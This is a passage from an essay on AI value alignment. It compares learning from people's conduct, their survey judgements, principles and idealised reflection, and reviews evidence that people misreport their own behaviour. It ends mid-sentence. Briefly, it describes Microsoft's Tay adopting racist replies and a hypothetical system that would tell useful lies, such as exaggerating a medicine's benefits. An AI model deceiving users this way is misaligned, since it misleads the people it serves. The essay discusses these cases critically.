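In most such surveys, people answer each question once, which assumes they would give the same answer on another day. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by running up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. After excluding people who answered too few questions, the researchers had 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second.

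Participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, but less often on controversial ones. In the paper's abstract, the average rate of switching from the usual answer on controversial pairs is 10–18%, while in the detailed results it runs from about 10% to 14% for the four pairs that truly divided participants. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were consistent on all six repeated pairs.

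Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair. Answers changed more when a participant's own weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that people waver when a decision feels close. Some participants may have been indifferent, in which case picking a different patient each time would be consistent with their values, though Boerstler and colleagues note that the patients themselves would care who was chosen.

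Suppose a person gives her usual answer to a hard case 86% of the time, about the average in the second study. A one-off survey then has a 14% chance of recording the opposite of her usual answer. Even a model that had learned her usual answer perfectly would match a single recorded answer only 86% of the time. If her answers are independent from day to day, two of them would agree even less often, about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A developer who tests a model against single answers could therefore mistake the person's inconsistency for a fault in the model.

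The 86% ceiling may be slightly too high. Boerstler and colleagues count whichever answer a person gave more often as their usual one, so someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, not 50%.

The highest score a model can reach on a test depends on how many hard cases the test contains. If 80% of the cases are easy, with 99% stability, and the rest are hard, with 86%, a perfect model could reach about 96%. Delphi's 92.8% is therefore plausible for a test made up mostly of everyday situations, but it is weak evidence of how the model does where people disagree. Developers can't drop the hard cases from their surveys, because the easy ones reveal little about a person, as in the lottery experiment.

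Pooling many people's answers helps because individual departures from their usual answers partly cancel out, but these departures still make majorities look smaller. If 60% of people usually favour patient A and everyone gives the opposite of their usual answer 14% of the time, about 57% of answers in a one-off survey will favour A. In one of the real pairs, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, and Boerstler and colleagues think the instability makes it hard to be certain that participants prefer A.

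They recommend repeating the questions on different days when the stakes are high. Their samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might be either more or less consistent.

### Whether an average can justify anything

Even perfectly stable survey results would not explain why a system should follow the majority. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, deny that morality has answers of this kind. They point to prejudice against Roma people, which most of the population holds in some parts of Europe. A system trained on judgements there could inherit the prejudice, and collecting more judgements from the same population would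 only make the system reproduce it more exactly.

Delphi's developers reply that they meant to describe people's judgements and released the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents. *A Word on Machine Ethics (2021)*, an early response to Delphi, rejects this defence, arguing that a moral judgement is by nature a claim about how things ought to be. That objection seems too strong when a researcher uses Delphi only to predict survey answers. But Jiang and colleagues also used it to steer a story-writing program towards the most morally positive sentences, and in that case they were using predicted opinion as a standard.

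A better reply draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements about particular cases and looking for the patterns behind them. He later argued that ethics must "work from both ends", with principles of justice and people's judgements correcting each other. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi works only from judgements, and they present its hybrid versions as a first step towards using principles as well. This reply largely concedes the objection, because a principle that can overrule the majority needs support from something other than majority opinion.

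The argument from legitimacy might still hold. Elections give people a say, even though they don't prove that the winner is right. But Talat and colleagues call systems like Delphi "populism without democracy", because they appeal to a majority without letting anyone take part or argue back. The workers whose answers trained Delphi had no control over how it would use them.

The philosopher Hubert Etienne makes a similar complaint about the Moral Machine in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, calling its approach deeply incompatible with a moral investigation. He sees a danger to democracy in computational social choice, the use of algorithms to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Rigley (2022), in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, a summary of his paper on the subject, describes the moral compasses that the project recorded as "fickle, contradictory, and error-prone". The kidney studies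 give that description some support.

Awad and colleagues had already disclaimed part of the position Etienne attacks. They presented the website as a way to start a public conversation, and wrote that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. On that reading, the 39.61 million decisions are evidence about what people will accept, and someone still has to decide what the rule should be. This defence doesn't apply to a system that counts the votes and acts on the result.

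### What a short description leaves out

Many of Delphi's inputs are only a few words long. "Stealing money if you are bored", for example, doesn't identify the thief or the victim. Talat and colleagues also found health advice among the supposed moral judgements, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Citing a 2021 paper by Etienne, they add that being physically in a situation can change a person's moral stance.

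Jiang and colleagues can reply that their model, Delphi, responds to context when a user supplies it. Its output is "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" again for "killing a bear to please a child". In a test with 259 situations, adding context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, and the size of the change also matched in 74.5% of cases. But Delphi can't respond to an important fact that a user leaves out, as people describing their own quarrels may well do.

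The Moral Machine survey left out uncertainty. Its users knew exactly who would die, whereas real cars make a series of decisions without knowing how each will turn out, as Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* stresses. Awad and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable. That is a fair defence of the survey, but a weaker one of using its results to program a car. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that people who test machines on such dilemmas misunderstand what philosophers designed the dilemmas for.

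The format may also have created some of the preferences it measured. Users had to choose one group or the other, and the site gave them no option to treat everyone alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the original format had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. This casts particular doubt on the preferences for executives and women, since users who thought status or gender irrelevant had no direct way to say so.

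### Who answered

Neither project surveyed a representative sample of the public. Moral Machine users chose to visit the site, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. The Norm Bank's judgements come mostly from educated, white workers in the United States. Many of the situations they judged came from Reddit, particularly a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly.

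Awad and colleagues defend their sample by noting that the differences between countries match known cultural and economic differences, and that they remained fairly confident in the data after adjusting for who took part. This match supports the comparisons between countries more than the averages. If the site attracted young, technically minded people everywhere, its users in Japan and France could differ in the expected ways and still be unlike most people in their own countries. Awad and colleagues also suggest that the sample resembles the people likely to buy driverless cars first. That may interest a manufacturer, but pedestrians who never buy one will face the same risks.

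Jiang and colleagues accept the criticism and call for judgements from a wider range of people. Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India is "it is normal", although many people there consider it unclean. More Indian participants could correct that answer. But where participants disagree, a broader sample will add more conflicting judgements, and Talat and colleagues argue that a system cannot turn these into one moral standard without contradicting itself.

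## The case for principles and idealised reflection

Neither how people behave nor what most of them think is enough on its own to justify a standard, so some researchers conclude that AI ethics has to start from principles supported by argument. Others would start from what people would want if they knew more and thought harder.

### Mimetic and anchored alignment

Kim and colleagues call alignment "mimetic" when a machine imitates how people behave or what they say about values. Their definition covers surveys and moral language as well as behaviour, so an assistant is mimetic whether it learns from what customers do or from what they judge right. Alignment is "anchored" when designers tie the machine's behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. An anchored machine can still make exceptions, and the honest machine that Kim and colleagues describe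 could lie to a gunman who asks where someone is hiding.

Their argument against pure imitation has five steps:

1. Observation shows what people do, want and believe to be right.
2. No valid argument leads from such facts alone to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. A designer who says that a machine ought to imitate people therefore needs another premise, and that premise must itself be about what ought to be done.
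4. The obvious candidate is that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values observed in people. This is unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery.
5. The designer therefore needs ethical principles with some justification other than their popularity.

Kim and colleagues use Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of what can go wrong. Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and when some of them sent racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind. Microsoft shut it down. A defender of imitation who might say that Tay learned from the wrong people would need a standard of their own for choosing better ones, as with the robotic wheelchair. Kim and colleagues want whoever makes that choice to state and justify the standard.

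Step 4 is the weak point because it rejects only one candidate premise. Someone who defends conduct as the standard could say instead that people's preferences deserve respect as long as satisfying them doesn't wrong anybody else. That premise is about what ought to be done, so step 2 doesn't count against it, and it doesn't imply that a machine should cheat. Russell's first principle, that machines should realise human preferences, is another premise of this kind.

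A defender of moral judgements might propose that whatever wins a fair vote is right. Kim and colleagues reply that in 1838 Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. The example is a weaker objection to the argument from legitimacy, because a vote to exclude people from voting is hardly fair.

The is–ought argument therefore shows that every approach needs a moral premise, but not that conduct or judgement is the wrong target. Deciding whether either is the wrong target requires comparing the premises.

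### Testing the overpaid change

Kim and colleagues propose three principles. An action must be one that everybody with the same reasons could take, it must respect other people's autonomy, and it must produce at least as much total welfare as any alternative that passes the other two tests. They present these as necessary conditions for acting ethically that may not be sufficient even together. All three rest on the idea that reasons that justify an action for one person also justify it for anyone else to whom they apply.

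A theft illustrates the generalisation test. A man takes a watch from an open display because he would like to have it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it. He cannot rationally believe that everyone could act on his reasons while the reasons still held, so the theft fails the test.

In logical notation, let *C*(*a*) be the reasons of a person *a*, and *A*(*a*) the action. The plan passes only if

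◇ₐ *P*( ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ₓ *A*(*x*)) ∧ *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) )

The arrow means that person *x* takes the reasons to justify the action, *P* means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that". So *a* must be able to rationally believe that it is physically possible for everyone to follow the plan while *a*'s own reasons still apply and *a* acts on them.

Suppose a customer's reasons for keeping his change are that the cashier gave him too much and that nobody will find out. If every customer did the same, shops might count more carefully, but cashiers would still make mistakes and customers could still profit from them. Such a world is not hard to imagine, since two thirds of the diners in the restaurant experiment kept the money. Described this way, keeping the change seems to pass the test.

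The customer's plan does worse when it is described more broadly. Kim and colleagues require a plan to include the most general reasons that the person takes to be sufficient, which is why their thief's plan covers items in shops and not just watches. If our customer would keep anything of a shop's that he could get away with keeping, his plan fails for the same reason as the thief's.

The verdict depends on his real reasons, which he may not describe truthfully. Kim and colleagues (2018) themselves cite research showing that people rationalise their behaviour with false descriptions. The test is easier to apply to a program whose designers have written down the conditions under which it acts.

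The other two principles are probably stricter about keeping the extra change. The autonomy principle forbids a plan that conflicts with someone else's ethical plan unless that person has given informed consent. The cashier plans to hand back only what she owes, and she has not agreed to give the rest away. As for welfare, her loss may well outweigh the customer's gain if she has to make up the shortfall from her wages.

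Anchored alignment still needs data about people. In some places drivers push into traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere the same move could cause a crash. A self-driving car has to know the local opinion to drive ethically, but Kim and colleagues treat that opinion as a fact the principles apply to, not as their source. In the shop, a custom of letting customers keep a few coins might similarly count as the cashier's consent.

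### Where the principles come from

Principles also depend on human judgement. The generalisation test is credible partly because it rules out theft. If it permitted theft and ruled out rescuing a drowning child, most people would reject the test rather than change their minds about either. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend building formal theories of moral reasoning into AI systems, but they concede that people will ultimately have to evaluate those theories against human judgements.

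In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person begins with judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she gives up whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together.

Suppose a woman believes that stealing a watch is wrong but that keeping excess change from a cashier is fine. She explains this with the principle that people may keep whatever its owner hands them. Then she considers a bank that adds a zero to a payment by mistake. Her principle would let her keep the money, but she thinks that would be wrong. She can amend the principle to exclude things handed over by mistake, but then she has to give up her view that keeping the excess change is fine. Alternatively, she can look for a relevant difference between the bank and the cashier.

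Reflective equilibrium makes the contrast between mimetic and anchored alignment less sharp, because it starts from the same judgements that a survey would collect. But it allows a person to reject any of those judgements, even one that almost everybody shares, whereas a model trained only to predict survey answers is trained to reproduce them. Reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee agreement, since people who start from different judgements may settle on different principles.

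An alternative is to collect judgements only from people who have reflected carefully. Anderson and Anderson trained a program on the intuitions of professional ethicists, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people are the data of ethics, as perceptions are the data of science. Kim and colleagues object that ethicists disagree with one another and that their intuitions differ little from other people's. They also argue that we could check whether experts are reliable only if we already knew the right principles, in which case we wouldn't need the experts. This last argument seems too strong, because scientists can check perception only by further observation and reasoning, and they still learn from it.

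### What people would want on reflection

A designer could aim for the judgements people would reach under better conditions, instead of collecting the ones they have now. Ideal-observer theories, which philosophers such as Firth and Brandt developed in the 1950s, hold roughly that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed a related target for AI called coherent extrapolated volition. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, summarise it as what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united.

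This approach can use both conduct and judgements as evidence without treating either as final. A customer who kept the change because he never counted it made a mistake that more information would have corrected. The delegates who voted to exclude black men might have voted differently if they had held fewer false beliefs. A system that aimed at what people would want on reflection could therefore be better than the people it learned from.

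Designers can take small steps towards idealised reflection. They can ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems could model people as reasoners with limited time and infer what they would want after more thought.

However, nobody can observe what a customer would conclude if fully informed. Researchers can film customers to check a prediction about how many return the money, and interview them to check a prediction about how many think they should. If a designer is wrong about what customers would conclude if fully informed, no comparable test will reveal the error.

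The answer also depends on which improvements the designer makes. Imagine a customer who kept the money and cares only about himself. If he learns every relevant fact, including that nobody will catch him, he will keep the money with more confidence. If the designer also makes him impartial between himself and the cashier, he will probably return it, but only because the designer added that ethical requirement.

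Gabriel makes the general point using David Hume's view that someone can have full information, reason soundly about means, and still pursue any goal, including harming themselves or others. Other philosophers think some goals are themselves irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. But they disagree about which goals reason requires, so a designer who adopts this view has to take a side.

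People's values also change for reasons other than better information. Someone may take up an art to learn to love it, or come to accept an oppressive life because she sees no alternative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in such cases the later preferences are no more rational than the earlier ones, so a system can't determine which to serve through more information and reflection.

### Preferences as the target

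Gabriel gives three reasons not to align AI with the preferences people reveal in their choices. People want things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. Finally, people adapt to deprivation, so someone who has always had little may ask for little, and a system that served her preferences would help to keep her deprived.

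Economists have a formal argument on the other side, due to John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which require a person's choices under risk to be consistent with one another. Suppose also that people agree about the probabilities, and that the system must prefer one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility for an outcome *x* has to be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

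*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*)

Anyone who accepts the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem must accept that the system should add up people's preferences. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's preferences get. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person he would be would assume he was equally likely to be any of them.

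Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that people's preferences satisfy the assumptions a utility function requires. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not prefer either option, yet not be indifferent between them. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

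They also doubt that the data measure what the theorem is about. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories. Their answers may be a fair measure of enjoyment but don't settle whether such a model is acceptable once authors' claims are also considered.

A deeper objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or a friend's needs. A ranking of two options leaves those reasons out, so a system that has only the ranking has little basis for handling a new situation. For example, a customer who returned ten shekels because he felt sorry for the cashier may behave quite differently at a self-service till from one who returned the money on principle.

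Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the standards appropriate to its role, which all stakeholders should negotiate. On their account, a good assistant learns its user's preferences but treats them as a guide to how to help. It may refuse to harm other people, and it leaves the choice to the user when options are hard to compare.

Later papers also note that people's preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that common training methods fix the preference data when it is collected, while users and their societies keep changing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system partly creates people's preferences. A company that measures only whether users get what they ask for cannot tell whether its system serves them or has changed what they want.

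### Aspirations and agreements

Kazeev and Phan argue that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often damage the societies that hold them. Their evidence covers both conduct and judgement. Citing UNICEF, they report that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The two figures measure different things, so we can't infer from them how many parents act against their own judgement. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable, so a system based on people's judgements about bribery might be no stricter than one based on their behaviour.

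Kazeev and Phan propose instead that we build "the AI we wish we were". Its aim should be competence, which means solving the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The honesty limit is needed because a system that pursued only results would learn to tell useful lies. It might, for example, exaggerate a medicine's benefits because confident patients are more likely to take it. Where these commitments are not at stake, as in many disagreements between individualist and collectivist cultures, Kazeev and Phan want the system to adapt to its users.

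Kazeev and Phan respond to the charge that this list is itself a product of Western culture by arguing that each item has a benchmark outside public opinion. We can check a statement's accuracy against the facts, for instance, but could only use people's attitudes to decide what gender roles should be. But being able to measure whether a system is honest doesn't explain why honesty should take priority over loyalty or kindness. Kazeev and Phan concede that the commitment to external benchmarks belongs to a tradition.

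The list also seems too short to do what they want. They count over 130 jurisdictions where corporal punishment in the home is lawful, so the rule about lawfulness wouldn't stop an assistant there from advising a parent to hit a child. Accurate information about the harm might discourage the parent, but a firm prohibition would need a principle about the treatment of children.

Gabriel doubts that anyone will establish a complete and true moral theory, or persuade everyone else of it. He therefore looks for principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality. Human rights are one candidate, since people from different traditions support them for different reasons. Rights against violence have wide support but leave many questions open. Adding rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance, but those rights have less support.

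Another of his proposals uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Someone who might be either the customer or the cashier would probably choose a shopping assistant that returns excess change. This is an attractive argument for returning the change, but the agreement is imaginary, so on harder questions a designer again has to guess what people would choose, which nobody can observe.

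Actual agreement can be shallower than it looks. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on principles such as transparency, fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they mean and how to apply them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found something similar in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, which studied people's preferences in open-ended detail. Almost everyone seems to want truthfulness, but people define it in conflicting ways.

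### Standards that developers write down

AI companies already rely on written standards more than the usual talk of preferences suggests. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the raters who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT judged whether answers met criteria such as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, rather than simply reporting which answers they liked. On this reading, the company set the standard, and the ratings were evidence of how to apply it.

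Anthropic, which makes Claude, popularised a similar trio of "helpful, honest and harmless". Smart and colleagues found its influence throughout the alignment papers they read. Some papers used the trio as a guiding principle, and others used Anthropic's dataset for training or testing.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI gives written principles a more direct role. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and is then trained on the revisions. People's ordinary judgements still matter, because the model has to interpret words like "harmless", and it learned how people use them from human text. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that models could reason reliably about hard moral questions by imitation or self-criticism, though models have improved a great deal since then.

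A written standard can also be stricter than the one people apply to themselves. According to Kazeev and Phan, leading assistants already follow a higher, though not absolute, standard of integrity than the society around them. Such an assistant will draft a persuasive sales pitch but won't invent a customer's testimonial. This is their impression of current products, not a measurement, but if it is right, the companies have already rejected the average person's honesty as a target.

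Who writes the standard is a separate problem. Kazeev and Phan want companies to publish each version with their reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list a collective form of Constitutional AI among the methods that make the principles explicit. Publication also gives outsiders something to test a system against, but they may not test it. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI is value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

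## Misreporting: what people say they did against what records show

Whichever target a designer chooses, she needs evidence about how people behave, and the cheapest way to get it is to ask them. To check their answers, researchers need a record that doesn't depend on the person's word, such as a list of who voted or a log kept by a phone.

### Claims to have voted

American election officials record who votes, but not whom they vote for, and political scientists have long compared these records with survey answers. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012) point out in *Validation* that 78% of respondents to the 2008 National Election Study said they had voted in the presidential election, while turnout was about 57%.

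Some of this gap may come from who answers surveys. If people who don't vote also tend to ignore survey invitations, respondents will vote at a higher rate than the rest of the country, even if they all answer truthfully. Researchers call this nonresponse bias. To separate it from false answers, they have to look up each respondent in the records.

Ansolabehere and Hersh did this for a different online survey from 2008. A company that sells voter data matched the respondents to records from all fifty states, and false answers explained most of the excess in reported turnout. Enamorado and Imai (2020), in *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, matched respondents from two surveys about the 2016 election to a file of more than 180 million registered voters. Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Self-reported Voting and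 How it Distorts Turnout Models*, studied a Danish election.

| Survey | Respondents who said they voted | Respondents who voted, by the records | Turnout in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | 76.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Cooperative Congressional Election Study, 2016 | 83.8% | 55.7% | 58.8% |
| Danish National Election Studies, 2015 | 96.2% | 93.3% | 86.4% |

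In both American surveys, there was a large gap between what respondents said and what they did. Enamorado and Imai found that 30 to 40% of the nonvoters they matched to the register claimed to have voted.

The 59.8% in the table depends on Enamorado and Imai's decision, in this survey, to discard doubtful matches by hand after their software had matched people by name, age and address. Without that step the figure is 65.0%. They treat closeness to official turnout as a sign that the matching worked, which could hide some nonresponse bias, since people who answer surveys may vote more often than people who don't. But even at 65.0%, false answers would account for 11 of the 17 percentage points between reported and actual turnout.

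Danish data avoid this problem, because every citizen has a unique registration number that links the survey to the voter lists. Dahlgaard and colleagues could also look up the people who declined to take part, and found that only 77.9% of them had voted, so in Denmark nonresponse distorted the result more than false answers did.

The total error among the Danish respondents was small because only 6.7% of them had failed to vote, so it does not show that Danes are much more honest. Of all respondents, 3.8% admitted not voting. If nobody who voted denied it, about four in ten nonvoters falsely claimed to have voted, which is at least as high as the American rate.

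Comparisons between groups can be wrong even when the error in the total is small. In the full Danish records, turnout was about 25 percentage points higher among native Danes than among people of immigrant heritage. In survey respondents' own answers, the gap disappeared.

### Why flattery explains more than forgetting

Some nonvoters could have forgotten that they didn't vote. Ansolabehere and Hersh doubt that this explains much, because 98% of the interviews after the election took place within two weeks of it. Forgetting should also have led some voters to say that they hadn't voted, but almost nobody recorded as voting said so. The same respondents misreported only whether they had registered and whether they had voted. They were accurate about other things in the public record, including their race, the party they had registered with, and whether they had voted by post or in person.

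Social desirability bias would produce this pattern, since it leads people to overstate conduct that others admire and understate conduct that others condemn. Race and method of voting presumably reflect less on whether someone is a good citizen, so people have little reason to lie about them. But a memory that errs in the person's favour could produce the same pattern, so the direction of the errors doesn't prove that people knew their answers were false.

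Nonvoters who falsely say they voted tend to be educated, partisan and interested in politics. Such people feel the most pressure to vote. They also resemble real voters, so a researcher who relies on self-reports will exaggerate how much education and political interest affect voting. In Ansolabehere and Hersh's data, the usual predictors explained only a third to a half as much of the variation in actual voting as in reported voting. A system trained on the self-reports would learn which people like to think of themselves as voters.

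People still misreport when there is no interviewer. Ansolabehere and Hersh found false claims more common in their online survey than in earlier face-to-face ones, though they suggest the online sample may have contained too many people who follow politics closely.

In *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys*, Berent, Krosnick and Lupia blame poor records and failed matches rather than respondents. These problems would make some people who voted appear to have misreported. They note that researchers match fewer respondents to the register than the official registration rate implies. Enamorado and Imai reply that the official rate is too high, because registers keep the names of people who have died or moved. Bad records would also not easily explain why almost all the errors are in the same direction.

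Surveys may also overstate turnout because being interviewed before an election prompts some people to vote. According to Enamorado and Imai, a study of the 2012 election by Jackman and Spahn attributed three percentage points of the excess to this effect, six to false answers, and four to nonresponse.

### Ethics professors and their email

Professional ethicists might describe their own conduct more accurately than others do. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers, and 167 professors in other departments, and checked some of their answers.

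Before the survey, the researchers had sent many of these professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students, over almost a year. The emails asked about things like office hours and how to declare a major, and any reply that a person had written counted as a response. In the survey, about half of the professors said they answered every email from students.

Schwitzgebel and Rust could check 122 of the professors who claimed to answer everything. Of these, 31% had replied to all three messages, 39% to two, 25% to one, and 4% to none. They averaged roughly two replies, barely more than the 1.8 for all respondents who received three messages. Some professors said later that they had taken "student" to mean someone whose name they recognised, which would make their answers less false than they look.

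The correlation between the response rate professors claimed and their actual replies was only 0.14. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other.) Claimed rates correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with how wrong the professors thought it was to ignore students' emails. For the ethicists, the two figures were 0.13 and 0.38. The professors' claims seem to reflect their beliefs about how they ought to act at least as much as how they acted. However, three emails are a crude measure of anyone's habits, and that alone would weaken any correlation with actual replies.

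Their moral judgements hardly predicted their conduct either. Professors who thought it bad to ignore students replied to 63% of the messages, and the others replied to 61%.

Philosophers also overstated their membership of the American Philosophical Association. In the survey, 78% said they were paying members, but only 68% were on the association's list. Among those not on the list, 44% of ethicists and 39% of other philosophers claimed to belong. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that the list may contain a few mistakes.

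On voting, by contrast, the professors' answers were close to the truth. Of those who said they had voted in the 2008 presidential election and whose records Schwitzgebel and Rust could find, nearly all had voted. As in Denmark, almost everyone had voted, so they could look good by telling the truth. Ten claims to have voted appeared to be false. But only six eligible voters in the whole survey said they hadn't voted, so among the few nonvoters, false claims may have been at least as common as honest admissions.

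The 88 professors with complete records reported voting in an average of 9.2 elections since 2000, but the records listed 10.6. Schwitzgebel and Rust suggest that people forget local elections and runoffs. Even so, 30 of the 88 reported more elections than their records showed.

Expertise in ethics made no detectable difference to accuracy. Claims about email looked suspiciously generous for 38% of ethicists, 41% of other philosophers and 40% of professors in other departments. Asking professors whether they had been honest didn't help identify inaccurate answers, since only 2 to 4% in each group admitted to a dishonest answer. Most of the professors who answered inaccurately may have believed what they wrote.

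### Time spent on phones

Phones and websites can record exactly how long someone uses them, and few people care much whether a researcher thinks they spend two or three hours a day on a phone. Comparing these records with self-reports therefore shows how accurately people report their behaviour when they have less reason to flatter themselves. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in a meta-analysis of how far people's reports of their digital media use differ from the logs, collected 47 studies that had both.

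Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the average correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38. Reported use therefore accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use (0.38²). Questionnaires about "problematic" use, which researchers often treat as a sign of heavy use, had a weaker correlation with logged use, at 0.25.

In a separate analysis of 49 comparisons, the average report was within 5% of the logged average in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. Reports exceeded logs by 21% overall, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 6% below the logs to 54% above them, so Parry and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether people usually overreport or underreport.

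Self-reports can correlate strongly with logs and still be far off about the amount of use. In one study of 45 people, participants reported an average of 73 minutes, while the logs recorded 4. The correlation was nevertheless 0.87, because those who said they used the medium most generally did. A developer could have relied on their answers to rank them by use, but would have overestimated the time they spent by a factor of 18 from those same answers.

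Logs have faults too. Some count a program running in the background as active use. Parry and colleagues still think logs are less biased than memory. The errors in people's reports are not surprising, since we pick up our phones many times a day while doing something else.

### Which errors disappear in an average

It is tempting to hope that inaccurate reports will cancel out if there are enough of them. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Suppose that person *i* really spends *x*ᵢ minutes a day on a phone and reports

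*r*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is an error that everyone shares, such as a tendency to understate by 20 minutes, and *e*ᵢ is an individual error that is as likely to be too high as too low. In the average of *n* reports, the individual errors mostly cancel. If they typically measure 60 minutes, what remains is about 60/√*n*, which is 6 minutes for 100 people and 0.6 minutes for 10,000. The shared 20 minutes remain however many people answer. More data make the average more precise, but it settles on the wrong number.

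Flattering errors are shared. The errors about phones probably also pushed everyone in a given study the same way, although they look more random because half of the averages were too high and half too low. Each average came from one study, typically with about 160 participants. With the invented figures above, random errors would leave the average of a study that size off by only about 5 minutes, so most averages should have come close to the logs, but they rarely did. The shared error may have come from the wording of the question or the way the log counted.

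Errors can also vary from person to person. Parry and colleagues cite studies in which accuracy depended on how much a person used the medium, and one in which it depended on the person's well-being. A researcher who compares reported phone use with happiness could therefore find a false link, or miss a real one, because unhappy people misreport their use differently from happy people.

Accidental errors in yes-or-no answers cancel out only when equal numbers of people err in each direction. If 30 people in 100 did something, and a tenth of all answers are wrong by accident, then 3 of the 30 will deny it and 7 of the other 70 will say they did it. The total will be 34 instead of 30, and surveying more people won't correct the error.

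A researcher who knows how often answers are wrong can correct for this, though. If a tenth are wrong, one in ten innocent people is recorded as a false "yes", and the researcher can work back from 34 to 30. This lets survey researchers add random errors on purpose, at a rate they know, to protect people who would otherwise lie.

### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed the method, which he called randomised response, in 1965. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people have shoplifted.

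1. She puts ten cards in a bag. Seven read "I did it" and three read "I did not do it".
2. The respondent draws a card and doesn't show it to her.
3. He answers "yes" if the statement on his card is true of him and "no" if it is false.
4. The researcher counts the "yes" answers from everyone and works backwards to the number of shoplifters.

A shoplifter who says "yes" reveals little, because an honest shopper who drew one of the three other cards would also say "yes". This is meant to make it easier for shoplifters to tell the truth.

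Let *p* be the probability of drawing "I did it", which is 0.7 here, and let *π* be the unknown share of people who have shoplifted. Shoplifters say "yes" when they draw "I did it", and everyone else says "yes" when they draw "I did not do it". The total share of "yes" answers, *λ*, is therefore

*λ* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)

Rearranging this gives

*π* = (*λ* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If 42% of people say "yes", then *π* = (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30. The researcher concludes that 30% have shoplifted, without learning who did. The method fails if *p* is 0.5, because shoplifters and others would then say "yes" equally often, and the formula would divide by zero.

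The price is precision. With *n* respondents, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is

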